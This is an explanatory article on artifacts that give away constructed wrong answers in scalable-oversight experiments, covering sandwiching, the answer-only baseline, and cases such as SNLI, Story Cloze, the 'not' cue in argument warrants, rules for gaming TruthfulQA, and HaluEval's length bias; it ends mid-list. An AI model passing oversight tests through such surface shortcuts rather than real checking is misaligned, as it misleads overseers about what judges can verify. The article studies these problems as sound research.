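# Artifacts that give away constructed wrong answers in AI oversight experiments

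## What constructed wrong answers are for, and what counts as an artifact

An oversight experiment tests how well a judge, either a person or an AI model, can tell correct answers from wrong ones without an easy way to check them. The answers usually come from an AI system. Researchers run these experiments because developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings, and this training rewards whatever the raters approve. When a question is too hard for the raters, a wrong answer that looks right can earn the same reward as a correct one. Research on supervising AI systems on such tasks is called scalable oversight.

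In a typical experiment, the judge sees a question and one or more answers. The researchers know which answers are correct but hide this until they score the judge. Some judges work alone, while others get an aid, such as a critique, in which a model lists problems with the answer; a debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers; or a chat with an AI assistant. The researchers measure accuracy, the share of answers the judge gets right. The gain in accuracy from an aid is called its uplift.

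The judge's lack of knowledge is deliberate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people exam questions from specialised fields, and questions about a long short story that they could consult for only five minutes. They followed a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching, which calls for a task that the model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. The experts take no part until the end, when they evaluate the result. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using the answer keys of existing tests instead of experts.

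Take an invented case. A judge who never studied physics reads the following question. A car is travelling at 72 kilometres per hour when the driver brakes, and it then loses 5 metres per second of speed every second. How far does it go before it stops? Below the question stands an explanation:

> A speed of 72 kilometres per hour is 20 metres per second. The brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, so the car stops after 4 seconds. Its average speed over those 4 seconds is 10 metres per second, so it travels 40 metres.

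This explanation is correct. If every explanation in the experiment were correct, a judge who approved everything would score perfectly, so the researchers also need explanations they know are wrong.

### Why researchers make wrong answers on purpose

A multiple-choice test comes with an answer key and a set of wrong options, called distractors. Distractors are also constructed wrong answers, because the test writer made them up to be wrong.

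Open-ended tasks, such as summarising a story or writing a program, usually have no answer key. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find problems in summaries, with and without critiques from a model. People with critiques reported more problems, but the researchers could not objectively tell whether these people had found more real flaws or had accepted bad critiques of good summaries. They got round this by using summaries that people had written to mislead. Each writer recorded the flaw they had put in, and later checked whether the judges had found that flaw.

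The alternative is to collect wrong answers that occur naturally in honest attempts and have experts label them. This is slow, and the labels can remain in doubt. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians evaluate a model's long answers to medical exam questions, most of which were chosen because the model had answered them incorrectly. The clinicians typically spent about half an hour on each question, with internet access. For nearly a third of the questions, neither of the two clinicians arrived at the answer in the key. The clinicians or the key may have been mistaken, or British and American practice may differ, so the labels for those answers aren't secure.

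Naturally occurring errors can also be too rare. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique computer code. They inserted bugs partly because many unmodified answers contain no severe problem. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, the labelled responses contained almost no conceptual errors behind correct final answers, so the team planted some of these errors to test whether its checkers would catch them.

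A constructed wrong answer also comes with a description of its flaw. The description matters because a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and still be scored as correct. Recchia and colleagues built their collection partly so that researchers could check whether judges find the actual error. McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques agreed more often when they had a description of the bug.

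Finally, construction lets researchers set the proportion of wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes consultancy, a design in which a single expert or model argues for one answer, and researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers to the consultant is therefore right only half the time.

### Three routes to a wrong answer

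Researchers obtain constructed wrong answers in three ways: a person writes one, a model generates one, or a person, model or program edits a correct answer. Some projects combine these methods. For one dataset in *FindTheFlaws*, a model drafted flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtler.

Suppose that a person has to write a wrong explanation for the braking car. It might read:

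> The car definitely needs 80 metres. It goes 20 metres per second and it takes 4 seconds to stop.

The flaw is that the writer treats the car as if it kept its starting speed until it stopped. The artifacts are the shortness of the text, the missing conversion from kilometres per hour and the word "definitely". They appear because the writer chose a wrong conclusion first and had no real working to report. Instructions to writers may do little to prevent this. Saunders and colleagues asked their writers for severe flaws that would take a reader a long time to find, but this instruction didn't cover tone or length.

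A model, prompted to produce a convincing explanation that contains the same error, might generate this:

> To determine the stopping distance, we first convert the speed: 72 kilometres per hour equals 20 metres per second. With a constant deceleration of 5 metres per second every second, the car comes to rest after 4 seconds. Since it is travelling at 20 metres per second when braking begins, it covers a total distance of 80 metres. This result is consistent with typical braking behaviour at this speed.

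The flaw is unchanged. The artifact is now the formal register, the extra length and the closing reassurance, none of which appears in the correct explanation. These differences arise because different processes produced the correct and wrong texts. Something similar happens in real datasets. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of AI judges, starts from existing datasets for its correct answers and has a model expand some of them, but it gets its wrong answers by prompting a model to commit a specified type of error. Any habit that this prompt brings out in the model can then appear only in the wrong answers.

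Editing leaves most of the text as it was. An editor who wants the stopping time to be wrong might produce this:

> A speed of 72 kilometres per hour is 20 metres per second. The brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, so the car stops after 5 seconds. Its average speed over those 4 seconds is 10 metres per second, so it travels 50 metres.

The flaw here is a division error, since a car that loses 5 metres per second every second needs 4 seconds to lose 20. The length and tone closely match those of the correct explanation. The artifact is the stray "4" in the last sentence, which the editor forgot to change. It sits at the splice, where edited text meets the original. Someone who had honestly arrived at 5 seconds would most likely have carried the 5 forward, so even a reader who knows no physics can detect the edit from the mismatch.

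Some researchers take care to keep a planted error consistent with the rest of the text. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests judges of mathematical reasoning, a program replaces every occurrence of the correct final value with the same wrong number, so that the reasoning still supports the conclusion. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), the researchers planted defects in a written specification and edited every passage that discussed the affected quantities, so that no contradiction in the document would reveal the defects. The same treatment would change the stray "4" to a "5". The braking explanation would then be consistently wrong throughout, and a judge would have to notice the division to catch the error.

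### What separates a flaw from an artifact

The flaw is the error that makes an answer wrong. An artifact is a feature, other than the flaw, that comes from how someone made the answer and predicts its label (correct or wrong). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used the term for patterns that paid writers leave in language-processing datasets.

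A feature predicts the label when it is more common on one side than on the other. In that case P(wrong | feature), the share of wrong answers among those with the feature, differs from P(wrong), the share in the whole experiment. If half of all explanations are wrong, but eight in ten of those containing "definitely" are wrong, the word predicts the label. Nobody can therefore identify an artifact from one answer alone. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect, because the problem lies in how examples are distributed. The three wrong explanations above only illustrate what might happen across hundreds of items. Because an artifact is a difference between the two sides, researchers can remove some artifacts without changing the wrong answers. If a model rewrote the correct explanations in the same formal and padded style as the wrong ones,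 length and register would no longer distinguish the two sides.

The condition about origin requires an artifact to come from the way a wrong answer was constructed, which rules out clues that honest errors also carry. A student who is unsure of the physics, for example, may write "I think" more often than one who knows it. A judge who treats the phrase as a warning is relying on something other than the calculation, but the phrase is not an artifact. It comes from the student's uncertainty and will appear in other unsure students' work too.

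The stray "4" is harder to classify. A contradiction is itself an error, and honest reasoners do contradict themselves, so a judge who rejects the explanation because of it has arguably done some legitimate checking. But the explanation would be just as wrong without the contradiction, and careless editing produces such contradictions for reasons unrelated to how people or models go wrong. If they appear much more often in edited answers than in naturally occurring wrong ones, it makes sense to treat the excess as an artifact.

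Constructed and naturally occurring wrong answers can also differ in the flaws they contain. McAleese and colleagues report that the bugs their contractors inserted were on average more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that raters had already noticed in unmodified code. Such a gap can exist without any artifacts, so removing them all would not close it.

### Present, detectable, used

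Three claims about artifacts are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

An artifact is present when the feature and the label are correlated across the set of answers, whether or not anyone reads them.

Whether an artifact is detectable depends on who is looking and how prepared they are. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled explanations can learn that the wrong ones tend to be shorter. A judge who reads a few dozen and is never told which were wrong is unlikely to discover that pattern, though they may already have a suspicion that happens to be right, such as that people who write "definitely" are bluffing. An attentive reader can find the stray "4" without any training.

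A judge uses an artifact when it helps cause the verdict. A judge who could spot the stray "4" may still skim past it, or may decide by working through the division. Asking judges for their reasons helps a little, but people and models can respond to tone without being aware of it. Altering the artifact while leaving the flaw in place gives better evidence. If judges reject the explanation less often once both numbers read "5", at least some of them were relying on the mismatch.

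A judge can use an artifact only if the artifact is present and the judge can detect it. Both conditions can hold without the judge using it, so a classifier's success on a dataset does not establish that any judge used the same cue.

### Why it matters for what the experiment measures

An artifact exists only because of the experiment. For example, an experimenter might edit a correct explanation to make it wrong and forget to change one of the numbers. An engineer who misremembers how to compute a stopping time will write a wrong explanation that is internally consistent, so a judge who scored well by spotting leftover numbers will find none. Accuracy that depends on artifacts will not carry over to real errors, however high it is in the laboratory.

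The same worry applies to aids such as AI critics. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on code with inserted bugs. If such bugs carry artifacts, the critic could learn them, and that could explain part of its uplift on other inserted bugs. They also tested the critic on bugs that earlier raters had found in unmodified code, where artifacts of insertion can't help.

Poor carry-over from planted errors to real ones does not prove that the planted errors contain artifacts. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the researchers planted errors in correct answers to database questions, and their checks stopped these errors more often than the model's own mistakes. When a planted error changed the database query, they had the model rewrite its answer to match the new result, which removes one obvious sign of editing. They concluded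 that real errors are harder to catch, and did not attribute the gap to artifacts.

An artifact can also lower a judge's score. A judge may take the formal tone and closing reassurance of the generated explanation as signs of competence, and approve its wrong answer of 80 metres over the correct 40 in the plainer explanation. The tone and reassurance still predict which answer is wrong, but the judge treats them as evidence that it is right. The judge then scores below their checking accuracy, which is the accuracy they reach on answers with no usable artifact. An experimenter who sees only the final score could conclude that the judge is unable to check answers, when the problem is in the materials.

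## Artifacts in wrong answers written by people

Much of the early evidence on artifacts comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The system takes the premise as true and labels the hypothesis "entailment" if the premise makes it true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. The premise corresponds to the evidence in an oversight experiment, and the hypothesis to the answer that a judge has to accept or reject.

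### How people write false statements to order

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 550,000 such pairs. For each photo caption, a crowd worker, paid to do small tasks online, wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. A later dataset, MultiNLI, took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other kinds of text.

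Workers who have to write many such sentences have good reason to look for shortcuts. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence says only that at least three people are on a loading dock, which is vague enough to be safe. The neutral sentence says that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, a purpose the caption neither confirms nor rules out. The false sentence says that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

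Gururangan and colleagues found the same habits across the dataset. True hypotheses tend to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add causes and purposes, or adjectives that the caption doesn't support, such as "tall" and "sad". False hypotheses contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often. They also contain "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

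Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The guidelines for SNLI showed workers a caption about two dogs running through a field, with a sample sentence for each label. The true sample mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral sample had the dogs running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, because its wording overlaps with the sentences they wrote. They did not test this by collecting new sentences with a different example.

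Length also differs by label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the true hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have made many true ones by deleting words from the caption and many neutral ones by adding something.

None of these cues is decisive by itself, and even the most revealing words are rare. But a classifier can add up many weak cues over thousands of items, which is how the standard test for artifacts works.

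### The answer-only baseline

The test measures how well a classifier can predict the labels without the information that it would need to work them out. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the general procedure. Applied to answers, it runs as follows:

1. Hide the part of every item that a judge would need to check the answer, such as the premise, passage or question.
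2. Divide the remaining answers, with their labels, into a training set and a held-out test set.
3. Train a new classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, and compare this with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, known as the majority class.

The comparison in the last step matters because the labels may be unbalanced. If 85% of the answers are correct, a classifier that scores 85% may have learned nothing. The size of the test set matters too. When half the answers are wrong, the standard error of a score from guessing is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of test items. With 200 items this is 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 56% could be luck. Oversight experiments with a few hundred answers can therefore detect only fairly strong artifacts this way.

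Classifiers can beat the majority-class baseline on NLI without seeing the premise, although the task should be impossible to do well that way. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls predicting the label from a single sentence ill-defined. Gururangan and colleagues gave only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that looks at the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for the majority class. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the majority class. Two other classifiers produced similar results.

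They then used fastText to split each test set, calling an item easy if fastText labelled it correctly and hard if it did not. They trained three of the strongest NLI systems of the time on complete pairs and scored them on each part. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the systems relied on artifacts even when they had the premise, but an item can be hard for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a doubtful label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that the baseline's own score establishes only that a cue exists.

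In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a small neural network, which beat the majority-class baseline on six of them. The accuracies below are percentages on the test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses one of its development sets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
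|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic systems generated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | A program swapped a word in the premise | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added to or removed from the premise | 85.3 | 85.3 |
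| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a name or noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | Photo captions, simplified | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The hypothesis-only score was about twice the majority-class baseline on SNLI, and the next largest relative gain was on MultiNLI. These are the two datasets in which people wrote sentences to fit a label, which is consistent with the explanation that writers take shortcuts. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general pattern linking how a dataset was made to the size of its gain. The gain on SPR, for example, was 21 points, although nobody wrote its hypotheses by hand.

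### When one person writes both the right and the wrong answer

If some people write the correct answers and others write the wrong ones, differences in personal style will predict the label. Having the same person write both seems like an easy fix. For the Story Cloze task, a test of commonsense understanding, crowd workers read the first four sentences of a short story and each wrote a right ending and a wrong one. Both endings had to make sense when read alone. Other workers then rated the completed stories, and the final dataset includes only those in which the right ending was rated coherent and the wrong one neutral.

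Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories. Its features were length, short sequences of words and sequences of four characters. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the word sequences with their parts of speech, so "the girl smiled" would become something like "the noun verb". The classifier labelled single endings correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

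It did better when it was given both endings and the constraint that exactly one was right. In that form, which is the actual Story Cloze task, it reached 72.4%, only 2.3 points behind the best published system at the time. Oversight experiments that put two answers side by side could have the same problem, since a difference in style that is weak evidence about one answer may be enough to choose between two.

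The wrong endings were slightly shorter, averaging 8.47 words to the right endings' 8.75. They had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", and they more often began with a name. The right endings used "and" more often. Earlier research had also found fewer pronouns and more negative language in deceptive writing. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing a wrong ending puts the writer in a different state of mind, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

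They also compared the right endings with the endings of the original stories, where one person had written all five sentences. Both kinds were correct, but the classifier distinguished them with 68.5% accuracy, partly because the original endings were longer. An experimenter who takes correct answers from one source and asks people to write wrong ones for the experiment may therefore create artifacts unrelated to falsehood.

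Instructions to writers may reduce these artifacts. COPA, another commonsense dataset, asks which of two alternatives fits a given sentence. Its designers told writers to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. The same kind of classifier scored 53.2% on it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Schwartz and colleagues caution that COPA has only 1,000 examples, which may explain part of the result.

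### Argument comprehension and the word "not"

A later case involves a stronger model and a more direct test of what the model had learned. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task contains a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The distractor is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

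Untrained people choose the right warrant about 80% of the time. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained the language model BERT on the task 20 times. Its best run reached 77%, and the median was 71%. These scores were surprising because the items require outside knowledge, such as what a search engine is, and the training set had only 1,210 items.

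Niven and Kao first looked for words that appear in only one warrant of a pair. They define a word's coverage as the share of items in which this happens, and its productivity as the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% over the whole dataset. Someone who always chose the warrant with "not", and guessed on the other items, would score about 57%. But on the test set alone, productivity was only 52%, so "not" cannot by itself explain BERT's score of 77%. BERT must have combined it with other cues. Niven and Kao also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

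They then trained BERT on the warrants alone. Its best run reached 71%, compared with 77% on complete items. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two, so they concluded that cues could account for the whole 77%. This argument is loose because it adds up gains in best scores from separate experiments, and the best of 20 runs depends partly on luck.

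Their second experiment is more convincing. For each test item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the labels of the two warrants swapped. For example, when "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant becomes the one that says all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, which balances every cue in the warrants, including cues that nobody had identified. A model that chooses by the warrants alone therefore gets exactly half the items right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% and never got above 53%.

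### Multiple-choice tests

Teachers have long had rules for writing good wrong answers for multiple-choice tests. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) took 19 such rules from research on educational testing, for example that every wrong answer should be plausible and that all the options should fit the question grammatically. It compared 23 language models with human annotators and used the model that agreed with them most to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against these rules. Four of the benchmarks came from student exams, and crowd workers, researchers and language models produced the others.

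Between 25% and 64% of items in the exam-based benchmarks broke two or more rules, compared with 77% to 100% in the rest. Balepur and colleagues report that the model flagged implausible distractors in 11% of the exam items and 56% of the others, and grammatical mismatches in 5% of the exam items and 44% of the others. The writers' training may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also differ in subject, with most of the non-exam benchmarks testing common sense. The model is also an imperfect judge of these rules. It agreed with human annotators on about 82% of their labels for benchmark items.

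Most of the rules concern clarity, and breaking them doesn't necessarily give the answer away. Models correctly answered 75% of the items with two or more violations and 83% of the others, so badly written items seem to confuse models more than they help them. The audit supports the limited claim that when people without training in test writing produce distractors, many are easy to dismiss.

In *TruthfulQA*, one of the 12 benchmarks, the wrong options can together give away the correct one. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote its 817 questions so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. They originally wanted models to write their own answers. To help score these, they wrote several versions of each correct and incorrect answer, many of them paraphrases of one another.

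The multiple-choice version reused these lists, with one correct option among several wrong ones, so the paraphrases became clues. If two options are "You will catch a cold" and "You will get a cold", both must be wrong, because they mean the same thing and only one option is correct. Often the correct option is the one that doesn't resemble the rest.

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, turned these observations into rules in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025). The rules are to discard any option that implies another or choose the odd one out, and then guess among whatever remains. He calculated that they could score 79.6% without the question, on a sample of items where random guessing would score 22.4%. A language model applying the rules scored 66.6%.

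In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, and tried to match the two answers in format and length. They also argued that models had probably not exploited the paraphrases much, because scores on the two versions were highly correlated and nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have done better on the old version.

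That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Shortcuts could add up to 12 points to its score on the old, five-option version without pushing it above its two-option score. The correlation is better evidence, although a shortcut that helped all models about equally would not lower it.

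The new version also has artifacts. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies a simple classifier to six surface features of each answer, including length, hedging and whether it opens with a negation. Without the questions, the classifier separates true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An opening negation is the strongest cue, appearing in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones.

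Negation is a sign of a false sentence in SNLI but of a true one in TruthfulQA, because TruthfulQA's questions invite a misconception and the truthful reply often denies it. A judge who distrusts flat denials would therefore be more accurate on SNLI and less accurate on TruthfulQA.

### When a high baseline doesn't indicate artifacts

A classifier can also beat the majority class by using knowledge about the world. The dataset DPR starts from sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and a program makes two hypotheses by replacing "they" with each of the two nouns. One hypothesis gives the reason as dogs being obedient, and the other as people being obedient. Anyone who knows about dogs can pick the right one without the premise. Poliak and colleagues' network did no better than guessing on DPR, but if a stronger model picked the right hypotheses this way, its high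 score would reflect knowledge that also helps to check real answers.

Poliak and colleagues consider using background knowledge about the world a defensible way to understand language, even if it misses the point of the task, and object mainly to statistical irregularities in the data. Such knowledge may partly explain their result on SPR. The hypotheses in SPR concern the roles that people and things play in events, such as whether a judge was aware of a dismissal. A classifier could do well by learning that people are usually aware of what they do and objects never are.

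The same applies to oversight experiments. In the braking example, an experienced driver may reject 80 metres as too long for a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour, without reading the working. The driver is judging plausibility, a skill that would also help them spot honest mistakes. Drivers would still score high on an answer-only baseline.

One way to separate the two is to ask how the classifier or judge succeeded. Balepur and colleagues had three models answer each multiple-choice item from the options alone and then guess the question. In one example, the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might use a shallow trick and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that.

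Balepur and colleagues counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly and failed to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, this criterion reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Across the 12 benchmarks, the share ranged from 4% to 23% and was no lower for the exam-based benchmarks than for the others. The method may miss some shortcuts because a model can reconstruct a question it remembers from training. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online.

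Another way to check for artifacts is to replace most content words with their parts of speech. When Schwartz and colleagues used only word sequences altered in this way, the classifier still reached 61.2% on single story endings. World knowledge can hardly explain that result, since the sequences no longer showed who did what. This check is easy, but it can't detect artifacts in the choice of content words, such as "sleeping" or "cat".

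A high score from a baseline that uses only part of the input does not identify the artifact, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. Researchers have to look for the responsible features separately, as Gururangan and colleagues did with word frequencies and sentence lengths.

### When a low baseline misses artifacts

A baseline near chance doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts, because a different classifier may still find them. The designers of Story Cloze tried nine baselines, including some that used surface features, and all of them scored roughly at chance. A year later, Schwartz and colleagues reached 72.4% from style alone. Similarly, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that a language model and some of the neural networks tested did no better than guessing. The task's designers took this as a sign that looking at words and phrases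 couldn't solve it, but BERT later scored up to 71% from the warrants alone.

The classifier should therefore be at least as good at spotting patterns as the judges in the experiment. Recent versions of the baseline use pretrained language models. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one, ELECTRA, on the hypotheses alone. A stronger classifier raises the score only modestly on SNLI, where fastText reached 67.0% and Feng and colleagues later got 70.1% from BERT, but the difference can be large, as it is on the argument task.

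A second problem is that some artifacts can't be detected from the answers alone, however good the classifier is. Feng and colleagues showed this with two altered versions of SNLI. In the first, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, so a classifier given only the hypothesis has to guess, but one that is also given the premise can read the label there.

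A baseline that sees only the premise would expose that trick, so their second version splits the clue between the two sentences. They added one code letter to each premise and one to each hypothesis. If the premise has an A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis has a B, contradiction when it has an F and neutral when it has a D. The other letters work the same way. Neither letter alone gives any information about the label, so a baseline that sees only one sentence gains nothing from the letters, but a model that sees both could use them to score perfectly without understanding either sentence.

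Real datasets contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the SNLI hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so the extra word let the classifier solve 15% of the items it had missed. In one item, the hypothesis says that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". With that word the classifier correctly predicts a contradiction, because children who face a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to people, but that is debatable, since people know that children usually smile for photographs.

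SNLI also has a cue of this kind that more clearly comes from how people wrote the sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word also appears in the premise in 8.8% of the true hypotheses, but in only 0.2% of the neutral and false ones. Workers who delete words from a caption get a true sentence with little effort. An answer-only baseline can't find this cue because it doesn't see the premise, but a judge with the passage open may notice that every word of an answer comes from it. To look for such cues, an experimenter has to train a classifier on the passage and the answer together, then find out whether it checks the answer against the passage or counts shared words.

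## Artifacts in wrong answers generated by language models

Many recent experiments use a language model instead of paid writers to produce wrong answers. Researchers give the model a question, usually with the correct answer, and ask it to write something false but believable. The correct answer normally comes from elsewhere, such as an existing answer key, so the two answers can differ in length, tone, formatting (bullet points, for example) or stock openings like "Of course". The wrong braking explanation, for instance, was formal and padded, unlike the correct one.

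### How HaluEval made its wrong answers

HaluEval is a popular benchmark that tests whether models can recognise hallucinations, meaning statements by a language model that conflict with its source or that no available source supports. To build it, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT produce 30,000 false texts, divided equally between answers to questions, replies in a dialogue and summaries of news articles. For the questions, they proceeded as follows:

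1. They took a question, its correct answer and some related background text from HotpotQA, an existing dataset.
2. They gave all three to ChatGPT and asked for a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The prompt described four ways to go wrong, with examples: contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't support.
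3. They delivered the same instructions in stages, as a conversation, to get a second wrong answer.
4. They asked ChatGPT to pick the better of the two and kept that one.

The prompt also limits the wrong answer to about five more words than the correct one. According to Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, the correct answers average 2.2 words, so a wrong answer could be three times as long and still obey the rule. Many pairs may be nearly equal in length, such as the correct answer "Conservative" and the wrong answer "Labour Party" to a question about a man's political party, but even a small average difference would help to predict the label.

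Li and colleagues included the last step to keep the more plausible and difficult of the two candidate answers. ChatGPT wrote both candidates from essentially the same instructions, so choosing between them can't remove patterns they share.

Another part of HaluEval avoids this problem. Li and colleagues collected 5,000 ChatGPT responses to ordinary user requests, and people found hallucinations in 977 of them. Nobody had asked ChatGPT to make mistakes, so the correct and wrong responses come from the same process.

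Li and colleagues then tested several models as judges, showing each judge one answer per question, picked at random from the correct and the wrong one. ChatGPT classified 62.59% of the answers correctly, and GPT-3 was at about chance with 49.21%. If the wrong answers had artifacts, these judges got little benefit from them. The judges saw one answer at a time, so they couldn't compare the lengths of two. They were also early models, and a current judge might do better, either by checking the answers or by picking up the artifacts.

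### Length in constructed and natural errors

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score such as length separates wrong answers from correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong answers have 12 and 30 words, and two correct ones have 8 and 20. The wrong answer is longer in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC of length is 0.75. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require a cut-off for calling an answer wrong or depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong.

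*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured length in this way on answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to questions from three datasets. GPT-4o mini labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts that included five example questions with answers.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
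| Average length of ten answers to the same question | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model finds its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the ten answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Length was competitive with methods designed for the purpose, especially on Mistral's answers, but none of the scores separated the two sides well.

These models were trying to answer correctly, so the extra length of their wrong answers is not an artifact. A judge who distrusts their longer answers would be right somewhat more often than chance in real use too. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models add context to keep a false answer coherent, and that a first error leads to further ones, but doesn't test either explanation. Refusals may also contribute to the extra length, since the study counts them as wrong and a sentence declining to answer is usually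 longer than a name or a date. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one dataset.

The labelling method can create a further link between an answer's length and its label. Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and treated any score below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the reference is "1813" and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches, which gives a ROUGE score of 2/13, or about 0.15, so this correct answer is labelled wrong because it is a full sentence. With no example questions in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answers predicted the ROUGE labels with an average AUROC of 0.908. The same lengths predicted GPT-4o mini's labels with an AUROC of 0.644.

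*The Illusion of Progress* also finds that wrong answers in HaluEval are longer, and takes this as a sign of a fundamental relationship between verbosity and hallucination. HaluEval can't support that inference, because its wrong answers came from a prompt that allowed extra words. To separate the effect of the prompt from any effect of hallucination, a researcher could have ChatGPT try to answer the same HotpotQA questions correctly and measure how much longer its wrong answers are than its correct ones. Any additional length gap in HaluEval would be an artifact.

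Even among natural errors, length may stand in for something else. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked six models about 856 chest X-rays and collected 15,408 responses. Length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.782 overall and as high as 0.908 for one model. But the researchers had used three kinds of request, and the link was weaker within some of them:

- 0.789 for requests to suggest possible diagnoses
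- 0.645 for requests to describe all findings
- 0.449 for yes-or-no questions about a single finding

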